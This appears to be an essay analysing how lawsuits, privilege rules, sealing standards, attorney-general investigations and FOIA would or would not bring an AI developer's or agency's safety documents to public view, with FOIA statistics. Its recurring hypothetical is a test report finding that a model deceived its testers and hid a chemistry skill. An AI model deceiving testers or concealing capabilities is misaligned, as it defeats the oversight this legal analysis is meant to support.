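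A company that resists a request has to show that the request is irrelevant or otherwise objectionable. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) applied that principle when OpenAI requested material from Tesla and SpaceX email accounts. More often, the lawyers negotiate. News organizations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement first asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*.

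Judges sometimes deny requests they find excessive. Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* describes OpenAI's attempt to get material from a separate case that authors had brought against Meta. The judge could not see why OpenAI needed the material, or how the burden on the authors would be proportional.

A company has to produce only the documents it possesses or controls, which can be hard to determine. OpenAI argued that it had no control over its employees' direct messages on X, because a California law bars employers from asking for access to workers' social media accounts. The judge ordered it to produce some of the messages anyway, SDNY Blog reported. The document might also no longer exist, because companies are mostly free to delete documents until they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. After that, they must keep the relevant ones.

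Depositions can reveal documents that written requests missed. Each side can normally take ten depositions of up to seven hours each. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyers questioned OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and learned that he could still produce a supposedly "self-deleting" memo by another co-founder, Greg Brockman. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reports that the judge ordered Sutskever to hand over the memo and answer more questions.

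A plaintiff can also require the company to send someone to testify on its behalf, but that person may not be much help. In the copyright litigation, a judge found that OpenAI's chosen witness "was not sufficiently or properly prepared", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). In the same ruling, she ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs Brockman's journal, which had come to light in Musk's case. Lawyers in one lawsuit can therefore learn from another what to ask for.

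### The same report under three claims

Suppose that three people sue the company, and that each gets as far as discovery.

An author who claims that the company copied her books to train the model can ask for records of which books it used, where it got them and what its staff thought about the legality, since proof of willful infringement can raise her damages. Whether the model deceived its testers is irrelevant to her claim, so her best chance of getting the report is its description of the training method. If that description mentioned a dataset containing her books, she could ask for the passage. The company would want to redact the rest, but many judges dislike redactions in an otherwise relevant document, so she might get the whole report.

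A donor might sue a company for breach of charitable trust, claiming that it took money for a charitable purpose and used it for something else. If the purpose was to develop AI safely for the benefit of humanity, a recommendation to delay an unsafe model and management's reply would both be very relevant. Elon Musk's claim against OpenAI is similar. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its board's brief firing of chief executive Sam Altman because they were relevant to the charitable trust and fraud claims.

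Before the trial, OpenAI tried to exclude the testimony of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, arguing in part that he had given no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let him testify about AI's power and risks, which she called "directly related to Musk's theory of the case". She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, in part because it relied on unsupported probabilities. If general testimony about AI risk was relevant, a company's report on deception by its own model should be too.

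However, few people can bring this kind of claim. Many AI companies were never charities, and generally only state attorneys general and a few people with a special connection to a charity, such as its directors and sometimes its donors, can sue to enforce its promises.

A customer claims that the model injured her by giving dangerous advice. If she alleges that the company failed to warn her, her case depends partly on what the company knew or could have known, and a report written before the injury could be her best evidence. But the report has to concern the same danger. If it describes a model that hid its skill in chemistry, and she relied on an older model's medical advice, the company will argue that the report is irrelevant.

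The customer might get more documents in a state court. California still allows discovery of anything relevant to the subject matter of the case, which is close to the broader test that the federal rule dropped in 2015.

In these examples, the author would probably not get the report, the donor probably would, and the customer's chances would depend on how she was hurt. The public's interest in the report is the same in all three cases, but even strong public interest cannot make up for a lack of relevance to the claim.

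### What the lawyers can hold back

The company could withhold the lawyer's note under attorney-client privilege, as an agency could. It might also try to protect the whole report by having its lawyers commission the tests. Rule 26(b)(3) protects documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. An opponent can overcome that protection by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and no practical way to get the equivalent elsewhere. An opponent would have a good argument if it could not rerun the tests because the company had never released that version of the model.

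The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege protects communications, not the facts in them. Even if the report were privileged, the plaintiff's lawyers could question a tester under oath about what the model had done.

The deliberative process privilege lets agencies withhold staff recommendations, but companies have no equivalent. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The company argued that its staff would discuss safety less candidly if outsiders could read the minutes. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, refused to protect routine safety reviews on that ground. If an agency had written the report, the testers' recommendation to delay the model would be among the easiest parts to withhold, but a company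 would normally have to give that recommendation to its opponent.

Companies usually list what they withhold as privileged in a privilege log. The log resembles the Vaughn index in a FOIA case, but the company gives it to its opponent and doesn't have to publish it. Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) explains that the two sides now have to discuss at the start of discovery how they will make these claims. Judges have both rejected and upheld OpenAI's privilege claims in the copyright litigation. The federal government can also intervene in a private lawsuit and use the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out.

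### Who may read what the company hands over

Most companies want a protective order before they produce anything sensitive. Under Rule 26(c), a judge may issue one for good cause to protect someone from "annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense". The order can forbid a line of questioning, restrict who sees the answers, or keep trade secrets private.

Federal law defines a trade secret as business or technical information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it. Much of the information about AI development fits that definition. A model's design and the mix of data used to train it could both qualify. A company could also claim that its tests are trade secrets, since rivals could copy them and the questions might end up in the training data of future models, which would make the results unreliable.

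Even the finding of deception might qualify as a trade secret. In most states, trade secret law can cover the knowledge that a method does not work, because it saves competitors from repeating an expensive mistake. The company could argue that a report that a training method caused deceptive behavior would show rivals which method to avoid. If a judge accepted this, the company's commercial interest in secrecy would be strongest for the safety findings that other developers most needed to see.

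When a company claims that a relevant document contains trade secrets, judges usually still order the company to produce it, but under restrictions. The federal court for Northern California, which covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for such cases. Material marked "attorneys' eyes only" generally goes to the opponent's outside lawyers, approved experts and the court, but not to the opponent. Under the model order, the lawyers and experts review source code in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection, and can print only limited portions.

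These terms make the most sense when competitors sue each other. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that kept a company's in-house lawyer from reading a rival's trade secrets, because the lawyer also advised the company on its business. But the terms can be harsh on other plaintiffs. If the company marked the report "attorneys' eyes only", the injured customer's lawyers could use it to prepare her case but could not show it to her. The company's lawyers choose the marking, and a judge usually reviews it only if the other side objects.

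The Constitution does not give litigants the right to publish what they obtain in discovery. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the leader of a religious group sued two newspapers for libel over articles about him. The newspapers demanded the names of the group's donors and planned to use what they learned in further articles. The trial judge ordered the group to name recent donors but barred the papers from publishing the information.

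The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that order. According to the text in Oregon State University's *Press Freedoms*, the justices reasoned that the newspapers had the information only because the court had forced the group to supply it. They wrote that depositions and written questions before trial "are not public components of a civil trial". A protective order does not violate the First Amendment if the judge had good cause for it, it covers only pretrial discovery, and it lets people publish the same information when they get it from other sources.

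The hypothetical report illustrates the last condition. The order would bar the donor's lawyers from sending their copy to a newspaper, but if a tester leaked another copy, the newspaper could generally publish it.

### Fighting over the seal

Lawyers generally file discovery material with the court only when they use it in the case, so anything that neither side uses stays out of the public file. In the hypothetical case, the company might ask for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial on the ground that the important facts are not in dispute. The donor could then file the report as evidence that those facts are in dispute, and the company would ask the judge to seal it.

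The Supreme Court recognized the public's common-law right to inspect court records in *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978) but left the details to trial judges. *Suggestion for a New Federal Rule of Civil Procedure* (Engstrom, 2026) points out that the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure still include no rule on sealing. The appeals courts have therefore set their own standards. Most require a compelling reason to seal a record, but the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, accepts something closer to good cause for at least some records.

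Federal courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, use the Ninth Circuit's two tests for sealing records. To seal papers attached to a discovery dispute unrelated to the merits, a company needs to show only the "good cause" that would justify a protective order. For most other records, it must show "compelling reasons". Under this second test, the judge must state the facts behind the decision, without relying on "hypothesis or conjecture", and weigh the company's interests against the public's.

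*Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006) is the leading case. A police detective claimed that his department had transferred him for reporting misconduct by other officers. According to the law firm KMTG, both sides agreed to a broad protective order, then later settled and agreed in the settlement to keep the records sealed. A newspaper asked for the records. The city warned that disclosure would endanger informants and hinder police work, but offered little to support this, and the Ninth Circuit upheld an order unsealing them. The court warned about agreed orders that put a whole case "under lock and key" (quoted in Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Public access right trumps parties' secrecy agreement*, 2006). It also held that embarrassment or the risk of further lawsuits does not by itself justify sealing.

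After *Kamakana*, judges disagreed about which motions required compelling reasons. Some applied the higher standard only to motions that could finally decide an issue. The Ninth Circuit rejected this reading in *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group* (2016), a case about an alleged defect in Chrysler vehicles. Vehicle owners had asked for an order making the company warn its customers, and both sides had attached confidential documents that the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, wanted to see. Judge Owens wrote that the higher standard applies to any motion "more than tangentially related to the merits".

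Judge Sandra Ikuta dissented because she thought the majority had overruled earlier decisions and made protective orders much less dependable. Her worry is reasonable, since a company that cannot rely on a protective order has more reason to fight every request for documents. But under the narrower rule, the public would have had no presumed right to see the evidence behind many important rulings.

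*Peter Velasco et al v. Chrysler Group LLC* records that the case then went back to the trial court, where Chrysler filed public versions of the exhibits with limited redactions. This suggests that Chrysler had not needed to keep most of the material secret.

If the donor attached the hypothetical report to a demand for more documents, the company could probably seal it by showing good cause. If she attached it to her opposition to summary judgment, the company would need compelling reasons. It could give one for the training method, because the Supreme Court in *Nixon* listed harm to a litigant's "competitive standing" among the grounds for secrecy. The finding that the model had deceived its testers would be harder to seal, since disclosing it would most obviously harm the company's reputation. The report would probably become public with the technical passages blacked out.

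Judges do not always accept that technical information is sensitive. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025) reports that the judge in a New York copyright case refused to seal parts of filings that OpenAI said contained "highly sensitive technological markers" and proprietary information.

This system is weak because both sides often want secrecy, or at least do not mind it. In *Cancino Castellar v. Mayorkas* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California held that the parties' agreement is not a sufficient reason to seal a record. But trial judges often apply the wrong standard, according to Engstrom, and a mistake may go unnoticed unless an outsider objects. A newspaper objected in *Kamakana*, and an advocacy group objected in the Chrysler case. An outsider who wanted the hypothetical report would have to notice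 the sealed filing, guess that it was important, and pay a lawyer to argue for unsealing it before either of them had read it.

### Settlement or trial

The company can avoid much of this by settling early. Under Northern California's model protective order, the plaintiff's lawyers must return or destroy confidential material within 60 days of the end of the case, though they may keep copies of court filings and their own work. If nobody has filed the report in court by then, it stays as secret as it was before. Public Justice, the legal group that argued for unsealing the Chrysler documents, says quiet settlements and sealed records helped General Motors hide a deadly ignition-switch defect for more than a decade.

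A trial is much more open. Judge Gonzalez Rogers's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) required the lawyers in Musk's case to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. But she closed an important hearing two weeks before the trial, according to Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026).

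The jury sees only a small part of what the lawyers have collected. Musk and OpenAI each had 24 hours to present their cases, so their lawyers had to leave out documents that might have interested the public but would not have helped them win. The rules of evidence kept out other material. The judge excluded a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's firing as hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement used to prove that what it says is true. The hypothetical report would be easier to admit, because a company's opponent can generally use its employees' statements about their work.

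A document that the jury never sees may still become public if a lawyer attaches it to a motion about what evidence to allow. In Musk's case, the judge mostly denied two requests to seal such papers, but let him black out one sentence in one of them.

### When a state attorney general asks

State attorneys general can skip many of these steps because most states let them demand documents and testimony from a company before suing it. They can start investigating from a suspicion, while a private plaintiff must have a plausible claim before discovery begins. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that federal agencies may investigate "just because" they want assurance that nobody is breaking the law, as long as the demand is within their authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry. California courts have applied similar limits to state investigators.

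An attorney general can also sue without showing a private injury. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private person can sue only after losing money or property, but the attorney general can seek civil penalties without showing that anyone lost either. Arbitration clauses in customers' contracts don't bind the state. California's attorney general also supervises charities, and so could have investigated the donor's complaint without her involvement.

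An investigator could therefore ask the company for every report on deception by its models, and might receive the hypothetical report within weeks if the company did not resist. But the public might learn nothing from this, because California makes it a crime for an investigating officer to reveal a company's confidential business information, except for limited purposes such as testifying in court. The state's public records law also exempts the attorney general's investigative files.

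The attorney general may also negotiate. The California and Delaware attorneys general investigated OpenAI's plan to convert its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation, and in late 2025 neither objected. California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Such an agreement can change how a company behaves, but the public cannot read the documents behind it unless the state publishes them or uses them in court.

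## What scholars expect each route to reveal

The written rules don't settle how much the public gets to see. Several legal scholars have argued about this, and their arguments imply predictions that can be tested against the record of AI requests and lawsuits. Most of them were writing about other subjects, such as chemicals, corporate law or surveillance, so applying their arguments to AI development takes some extrapolation.

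### Plaintiffs as investigators

Most legal academics think regulators are better than lawsuits at making risky products safe. But in *When All Else Fails* (2006), the law professor Wendy Wagner argues that when manufacturers conceal what they know, suing is sometimes the only way to encourage safety.

In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) assumes that the manufacturer knows more about the risk than the regulator does, and that a plaintiff can get the information but the regulator cannot. She cites a 1987 Kansas case about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. Evidence in the case showed that the manufacturer had commissioned studies of the device and dropped or concealed them when the results were unfavorable. It also showed that the company had burned hundreds of documents, so even this successful lawsuit came too late to obtain them.

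The assumption about regulators is the easiest to challenge, because many agencies can issue subpoenas (orders to produce documents or testimony) without asking a judge. In a Reuters investigation reprinted by Claims Journal, the defense lawyer Victor Schwartz said that a protective order cannot block the government, which can subpoena more detail about anything it notices in a lawsuit. Former officials replied that this fails when the lawsuit itself is secret. David Friedman, who used to work at the federal highway safety agency, called it a "catch-22", since officials have no reason to subpoena a document they have never heard of.

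If Wagner is right, lawsuits against AI developers should reveal findings about risk that the companies had not given to any regulator.

In *Discovery as Regulation*, Zambrano (2020) treats discovery as an outsourced version of an agency's subpoena power. Congress leaves much of the enforcement of employment, antitrust and securities law to private plaintiffs, and an agency doing the same job would have subpoenas. He is more interested in what the documents change than in who wins a case.

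His main example is a suit by Disney's shareholders over a $140 million payment to a departing executive. Discovery produced more than 9,000 pages of transcripts, business records and correspondence, and the court then found Disney not liable. Discovery still had effects beyond the dispute. Disney and a number of its competitors and peers reformed their governance because of what the documents showed, and the case informed new federal securities rules. By the same reasoning, an AI lawsuit could reveal a lot even if the plaintiff lost, and other developers might change their practices after reading the exhibits.

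One objection is that plaintiffs' lawyers work for money. Zambrano replies that lawyers who get paid only if they win or settle have good reason to pick strong cases, and that public officials also seek large penalties to help their budgets and reputations. This is a decent answer to the charge that lawyers file worthless suits, but not to the worry that they will ignore the documents the public most needs. A lawyer with an excellent copyright case may have no use for safety tests. Zambrano accepts that discovery has this limit, which agency investigations mostly avoid.

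He is more persuasive when he argues that private plaintiffs may know what to ask for. They are often employees, customers or competitors, who may understand a company better than any agency does. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later sued it, is one example.

### How much stays between the parties

Both scholars accept that some of what a plaintiff obtains may not reach the public. Zambrano cites some evidence that judges grant protective orders too often. Wagner lists settlements and nondisclosure contracts among the legal protections that help companies conceal harm.

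Reuters examined the 115 biggest groups of product liability cases that federal courts had consolidated over 20 years. It found that judges had let the parties file information about public health and safety under seal in 55 of them, according to Claims Journal (2019). Nearly all courts require judges to explain such secrecy on the record, but Reuters found that judges rarely did. The 55 include any group with some relevant material under seal, so the figure doesn't measure the share of important documents that stayed hidden. It also excludes documents that the parties exchanged but never filed.

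Plaintiffs' lawyers sometimes want publicity. In litigation over the weedkiller Roundup, they made public hundreds of internal Monsanto emails obtained through discovery. Zambrano acknowledges that lawyers can use such releases to push a company into settling. But the same lawyers may then accept secrecy as part of the settlement, because their clients are better off with the money than with a public record.

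A skeptic would therefore expect AI companies to give their opponents in court a lot of material, but would expect the public to see little of it except in the few cases that reach trial. Because people's legal claims are about money, copying and broken promises, the skeptic would also expect the released documents to cover those subjects more often than dangerous models.

Both sides have little evidence. Lahav (2018) complains in *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* that nobody knows much about what happens in discovery in different types of cases, so people rely on their existing beliefs and a few memorable examples. The Disney case is also a memorable example, so it may not show what discovery usually reveals.

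### A right that needs no injury

FOIA should reveal more than lawsuits about risks that have not yet harmed anyone, including many of the risks people worry about with advanced AI, because requesters do not have to show that they were injured and the agency must justify withholding information. Schulhofer argues in *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act* that access to information matters most in national security, where the government is responding to threats to public safety.

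For freedom of information requests to work, people have to use them for public purposes. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor who studies FOIA, has argued that commercial and individual requests that do little for democratic accountability have come to dominate the use of FOIA, in a passage quoted by FOIA Advisor (2017). A company checking on its competitors has the same right to file as a reporter asking about AI tests, and its requests add to the queue.

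Pozen (2017), in *Freedom of Information Beyond the Freedom of Information Act*, calls FOIA "reactionary" in two senses. He considers it procedurally reactionary because agencies disclose information in response to whatever requests arrive. It is politically reactionary, in his view, because it weakens the capacity of civilian regulators and exposes them to hostility, while corporations and the far more secretive security agencies escape similar scrutiny.

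For AI, this implies that requests to civilian agencies such as NIST should produce much more than requests to the NSA, as one would already expect from the exemptions. It also implies that answering requests will take time NIST staff could have spent testing models.

Pozen's argument is weaker if he means that FOIA itself helps to keep the security agencies secret, because they were secretive before 1966 and would be without the law. The best reply is that FOIA makes the secrecy look legitimate, because people assume a refusal is justified if a judge has reviewed it. Kwoka (2017), in *Is FOIA Actually Hurting Democracy?*, takes seriously the possibility that the law increases complacency about national security secrecy, and says she will have to "radically rethink" her defense of it. But she is not ready to give up on letting people request records. Counting released pages can test whether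 civilian agencies disclose more, but complacency is much harder to measure.

Pozen's earlier article, *Deep Secrecy* (2010), suggests a more modest use for FOIA, which is turning deep secrets into shallow ones. A secret is deep when a small group of officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something, and shallow when the public knows what kind of information it is being denied. The hypothetical test report begins as a deep secret because nobody outside the agency has heard of it. Even a single line in a Vaughn index would make it shallow, and a reporter could then ask Congress about it, but a Glomar response would keep the report's existence secret.

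### Opaque models in secret agencies

*The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) is about how the US government uses AI in national security. The outer box is the secrecy around this work. The inner box is the AI, whose outputs even its users may be unable to explain. Deeks argues that the two boxes together make it increasingly hard for Congress, courts, government lawyers and inspectors general to do their jobs.

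Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, summarizes the law professor's argument in her review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025). According to her summary, an agency's lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed, or whether intelligence officials used AI to write an important report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may not be keen to find out either, since both parties see AI as key to competing with China.

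If even official overseers struggle to get information about national security AI, a reporter filing a FOIA request will probably get less. Such requests would probably produce general policies and very few test results.

The inner box, the opacity of the model itself, has little to do with who owns the model. A company's engineers, like a government's, may be unable to say why their model deceived its testers, and questioning them under oath won't change that. Only the outer box, the secrecy around the project, gives a reason to expect to learn less about a government AI project than about a company's, and that secrecy depends on where the government puts the project. A civilian science agency could have an opaque model without the NSA's secrecy.

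Patel infers from the release of Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court opinions that the government could say more about national security AI than people commonly assume. These opinions had long been secret, but Congress required officials to review the important ones for declassification. The released opinions, though often redacted, showed the public how some surveillance programs worked and whether agencies had obeyed the rules. Patel also points to an October 2024 presidential memorandum that required agencies to list their high-impact national security AI systems every year. It did not provide for publishing the lists, but Congress could require unclassified summaries.

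This is good evidence that disclosure is possible, but it came from an order by Congress to review a whole class of documents, so it doesn't show that individual requests would have worked. That fits Pozen's view. In a FOIA case about the Secret Service, Judge Nina Pillard cited his 2017 article for the point that there are other ways to pursue transparency, according to Columbia Law School's *Federal Judge Cites David Pozen's Paper on FOIA*.

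### Public or private ownership

Deeks mostly writes about agencies that use AI, whereas Bostrom and Forethought ask what would change if the state ran AI development. Zambrano's point about insiders greatly strengthens Bostrom's brief remark that civil society is more transparent. A private developer has competitors, investors, customers and former employees, and some of them will have both a legal claim and a good idea of what to ask for. Merging the companies into one state project would remove the competitors, which is close to Forethought's worry.

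For a lawsuit to inform the public, it has to be about something the public needs to know. Even if xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI had reached discovery, the documents that would have helped xAI win might have contained nothing about safety.

The case for a government project begins with the complaint, made by Ackerman and by *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, that private development gets very little oversight. Applied to documents, the argument would be that a public agency has to answer anyone's request from its first day, whereas a company can ignore outsiders until one of them has a claim against it. Congress could also order the agency to publish its test results, much as it ordered the review of the surveillance court's opinions.

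This assumes the project would be housed in an agency where FOIA works reasonably well, and Pozen and Deeks give reasons to doubt that. It also assumes the rules would last, which Forethought doubts. A statute would be harder to reverse than a policy, but Congress can repeal a statute or add exceptions to it, as it did when it exempted the CIA's operational files from FOIA.

A project that relied heavily on contractors might combine the disadvantages of government and private projects. Deeks warns that technology companies could misrepresent how reliable their systems are or resist sharing their data and algorithms with the government, and FOIA may not cover what they don't share.

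### What people write down

Comparing an agency's copy of the hypothetical report with a company's copy assumes that both the agency and the company would have written it. But people who expect outsiders to read their documents may write them differently or not write them at all.

Wagner's *Commons Ignorance* is about companies that avoid learning what harm they do. Wagner draws on work by Mary Lyndon, another law professor, on why manufacturers do so little research into the long-term safety of toxic products. The research is expensive and seldom settles the question. Customers can't check a manufacturer's claims about safety, so they don't reward testing. A finding that a chemical causes cancer in rats does lasting damage, but a study that finds no cancer rules out only a few kinds of harm under one set of conditions.

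Tort law gives companies another reason not to research whether their products cause harm. A plaintiff generally has to prove that the product caused the injury, and the company's own research may supply the proof. Wagner cites a 1997 finding that 71 percent of the chemicals produced in the largest volumes lacked the minimum toxicity data in the major databases. The chemical industry's own trade association checked 100 chemicals and found inadequate data for 33.

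Some of this applies to AI. A test can show that a model deceives people, but a clean result doesn't prove that the model is honest. AI developers do have a stronger commercial reason to look for deception, because customers don't want a model that lies to them. They have less commercial reason to look for an ability that would matter only if a terrorist used the model.

Judges have sometimes assumed that liability has the opposite effect. In *Dowling*, the Ninth Circuit refused to protect the ship's safety committee minutes, reasoning that companies would continue routine safety reviews anyway, partly to avoid being sued over unsafe conditions. That makes sense for a fall on a slippery deck, where the injury is obvious and the victim will sue whether or not anyone took minutes. But Wagner is mainly concerned with harms that are slow or hard to trace, where the victim may never find out who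 was responsible.

Zambrano also cites research by Érica Gorga and Michael Halberstam that points away from Wagner's conclusion. They found that repeated demands for internal documents had led companies to improve their recordkeeping, monitoring and decision procedures. The two effects could both be real, since the prospect of a lawsuit gives a board good reason to keep careful minutes that may help its defense, but also gives an engineer good reason to raise an awkward worry by phone. Some people in AI companies already seem to think about who might read their words later. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever sent OpenAI's independent directors a memo in a disappearing email, as he confirmed in his deposition in Musk's lawsuit. In the government's search monopoly case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail.

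If so, the most revealing company documents should be informal ones written before anyone expected to be sued, and later lawsuits should turn up fewer of them.

Officials have similar temptations, which is why the deliberative process privilege exists. But the Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their policies and decisions, and companies have no such general duty. Secrecy may even make records more candid, because testers at an intelligence agency have less reason to soften a report if they are confident that no outsider will see it for decades. The agency that releases the least could therefore have the fullest record.

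Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes changing liability rules so that large companies must disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know. California's 2025 law on frontier AI does something similar by statute. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their risk assessments, so they can't avoid creating a record by declining to investigate.

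## What the statistics show

Federal agencies received 1,707,197 FOIA requests in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, a record and more than twice as many as ten years earlier. According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), 339,671 requests were past their legal deadline at the end of that year, 27 percent more than a year before. Meanwhile, the staff handling FOIA requests shrank by 14 percent, to the equivalent of about 4,800 full-time employees.

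### The ordinary request

Agencies closed about 1.6 million requests that year, roughly half of them without deciding whether to release anything. The most common reason was that staff found no records, which happened with 30 percent of all requests. In the other half, staff found records and checked them against the exemptions. They released all the records in 19 percent of these cases, some in 75 percent and none in 6 percent.

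Counting partial releases doesn't show how much information was disclosed, because a partial release can be a long report with two names blacked out or a page with only its heading left. Most requests have little to do with overseeing the government. The Department of Homeland Security received 60 percent of all requests, largely from immigrants and their lawyers seeking the immigrants' own files. Another 7 percent went to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

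The two privacy exemptions make up 61 percent of all the exemptions that agencies cite. Exemption 3, for information that other laws keep secret, makes up 7 percent, and Exemption 1, for classified information, makes up 0.2 percent. The Exemption 1 figure is low because hardly anyone asks about classified work, so it doesn't measure how often agencies cite the exemption when someone does ask.

Simple requests took an average of 49 working days. Agencies class a request as complex if it covers a lot of material or needs searches in several places. A request for every test report on deception by AI models would probably count as complex. Agencies finished 23 percent of complex requests within 20 days and three-quarters within 100, but about 2 percent took more than 400 days.

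### Defense, the NSA and the CIA

The government-wide averages are almost useless for understanding intelligence agencies, because those agencies receive so few requests. The NSA received 1,772 in fiscal 2025, about one in every thousand requests across the government.

Its figures appear in the *Freedom of Information Act Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The CIA's latest comparable figures come from its *Freedom of Information Act Annual Report Fiscal Year 2024*. The table's first three columns of numbers cover only requests that the agency decided by applying the exemptions. The last two give each exemption's share of all exemptions cited.

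| | Full release | Partial release | Full denial | Exemption 1 | Exemption 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, 2025 | 19% | 75% | 6% | 0.2% | 7% |
| Defense, 2025 | 32% | 58% | 9% | 3% | 11% |
| NSA, 2025 | 3% | 31% | 67% | 21% | 67% |
| CIA, 2024 | 14% | 8% | 78% | 47% | 48% |

The Defense Department as a whole granted requests in full more often than the average agency. The Army, which handles more of the department's requests than any other branch, denied only 5 percent in full, while the NSA, also part of the department, denied 67 percent. A Pentagon AI project could therefore be fairly open or almost closed, depending on which part of the department ran it.

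Pozen's criticism of FOIA implied that civilian agencies would disclose much more than security agencies, and these figures are broadly consistent with that. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people ask the agencies for different things. Some people ask the NSA whether it has spied on them, and it refuses to confirm or deny it, which is known as a Glomar response. The annual reports don't separate Glomar responses from other denials, so they don't show how many of the NSA's 720 full denials involved an actual document.

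The NSA withheld at least some information in 1,053 requests. It cited Exemption 1, which covers classified information, 740 times and its own 1959 secrecy law 1,005 times. It must therefore have relied on the 1959 law in more than 260 requests without claiming that anything was classified, so declassification would make no difference to those records.

The CIA cited both exemptions in nearly every request where it held something back. (The two agencies' Exemption 3 figures are not quite comparable, since the NSA counts each secrecy law separately and the CIA evidently does not.)

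The CIA also turns away many requests before it looks at any records. In 2024 it closed 39 percent of requests because the requester had not described the records well enough or had otherwise filed an improper request. Agencies across the government closed 9 percent of requests for those reasons in 2025. A reporter who doesn't know what an AI project's tests are called could easily have a request closed this way.

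Waits are also longer at the NSA and the CIA. Half of the NSA's complex requests took more than 400 working days, as did a fifth of the CIA's. The median at the NSA was 927 working days, or more than three and a half years, and its oldest open request dated from May 2011. The NSA granted one request for faster processing and refused 39, while the CIA granted one and refused 105. An AI test report released after three and a half years would probably describe a model that is no longer in use.

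The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, took an average of 20 to 30 days to process simple requests. That is a much better prospect for a reporter, but the average is a poor guide to how long a complex request for records of AI tests would take.

### Challenging a refusal

A requester's cheapest remedy is an appeal within the agency, which sometimes succeeds. The NSA reversed at least part of its decision, or sent it back for more work, in 22 of the 135 appeals it completed in 2025. The CIA did so in 23 of 130 in 2024. Some of these successes may have led only to another search that found nothing. Few people appeal. The CIA received 34 new appeals in a year when it withheld records in 846 requests, and half of the appeals it completed had taken more than 688 working days.

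Lawsuits are rarer still. The FOIA Project, a research group at Syracuse University that tracks these suits, counted 651 new ones in fiscal 2017. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) compares that with the 818,271 requests agencies received that year, which works out to about one suit for every 1,250 requests.

Plaintiffs who challenge Exemption 1 almost always lose. In *[Dis-]Informing the People's Discretion* (2014), Mart and Ginsburg studied decisions by the federal trial court in Washington and by the federal appeals courts. According to Perlin, plaintiffs won a full or partial victory in six of 163 trial court decisions between 1974 and 2012, or 3.7 percent. In a University of Chicago Law School interview, *Tom Ginsburg on “[Dis-]informing the People’s Discretion”*, Ginsburg agreed with a figure of "about 5 to 6 percent". The two figures may differ because they cover different courts.

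Mart and Ginsburg also found that the best predictor of disclosure was the kind of party involved in the case. Judges' politics did not seem to matter in most courts, but panels of the D.C. Circuit with a Republican-appointed majority had never ordered disclosure.

National security explains only part of why judges so often side with agencies in FOIA cases. In an earlier study that Perlin describes, the law professor Paul Verkuil expected judges to uphold agencies in 40 to 50 percent of these cases, because judges are supposed to decide them afresh. They upheld the agency in 90 percent, and in 89 percent when Verkuil left out cases involving Exemption 1, which covers national security. Another study put the rate for agency decisions in general at 60 to 70 percent.

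A low success rate for FOIA plaintiffs could mean that judges defer too much, or that plaintiffs bring weak cases because they are guessing at their chances. A well-known theory of litigation, by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, predicts that if both sides can judge their chances, they will settle the easy cases and fight only over the close ones, so each should win about half the time. But a FOIA plaintiff hasn't read the document and can't judge the chances very well, and advocacy groups also sue on principle.

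Perlin tried to separate these explanations by scoring how well agencies had justified their secrecy. The study used federal decisions on Exemption 1 since the end of 2009, taking every one found outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample from within it. Perlin scored the agency's sworn statements, along with the Vaughn index where available, from 0 to 3 without looking at who had won. Statements scored low if they merely repeated phrases from the classification order and high if they explained how releasing a particular record would cause a particular harm. Ten Yale students scored a sample of the statements without knowing the study's purpose, and their averages matched Perlin's scores.

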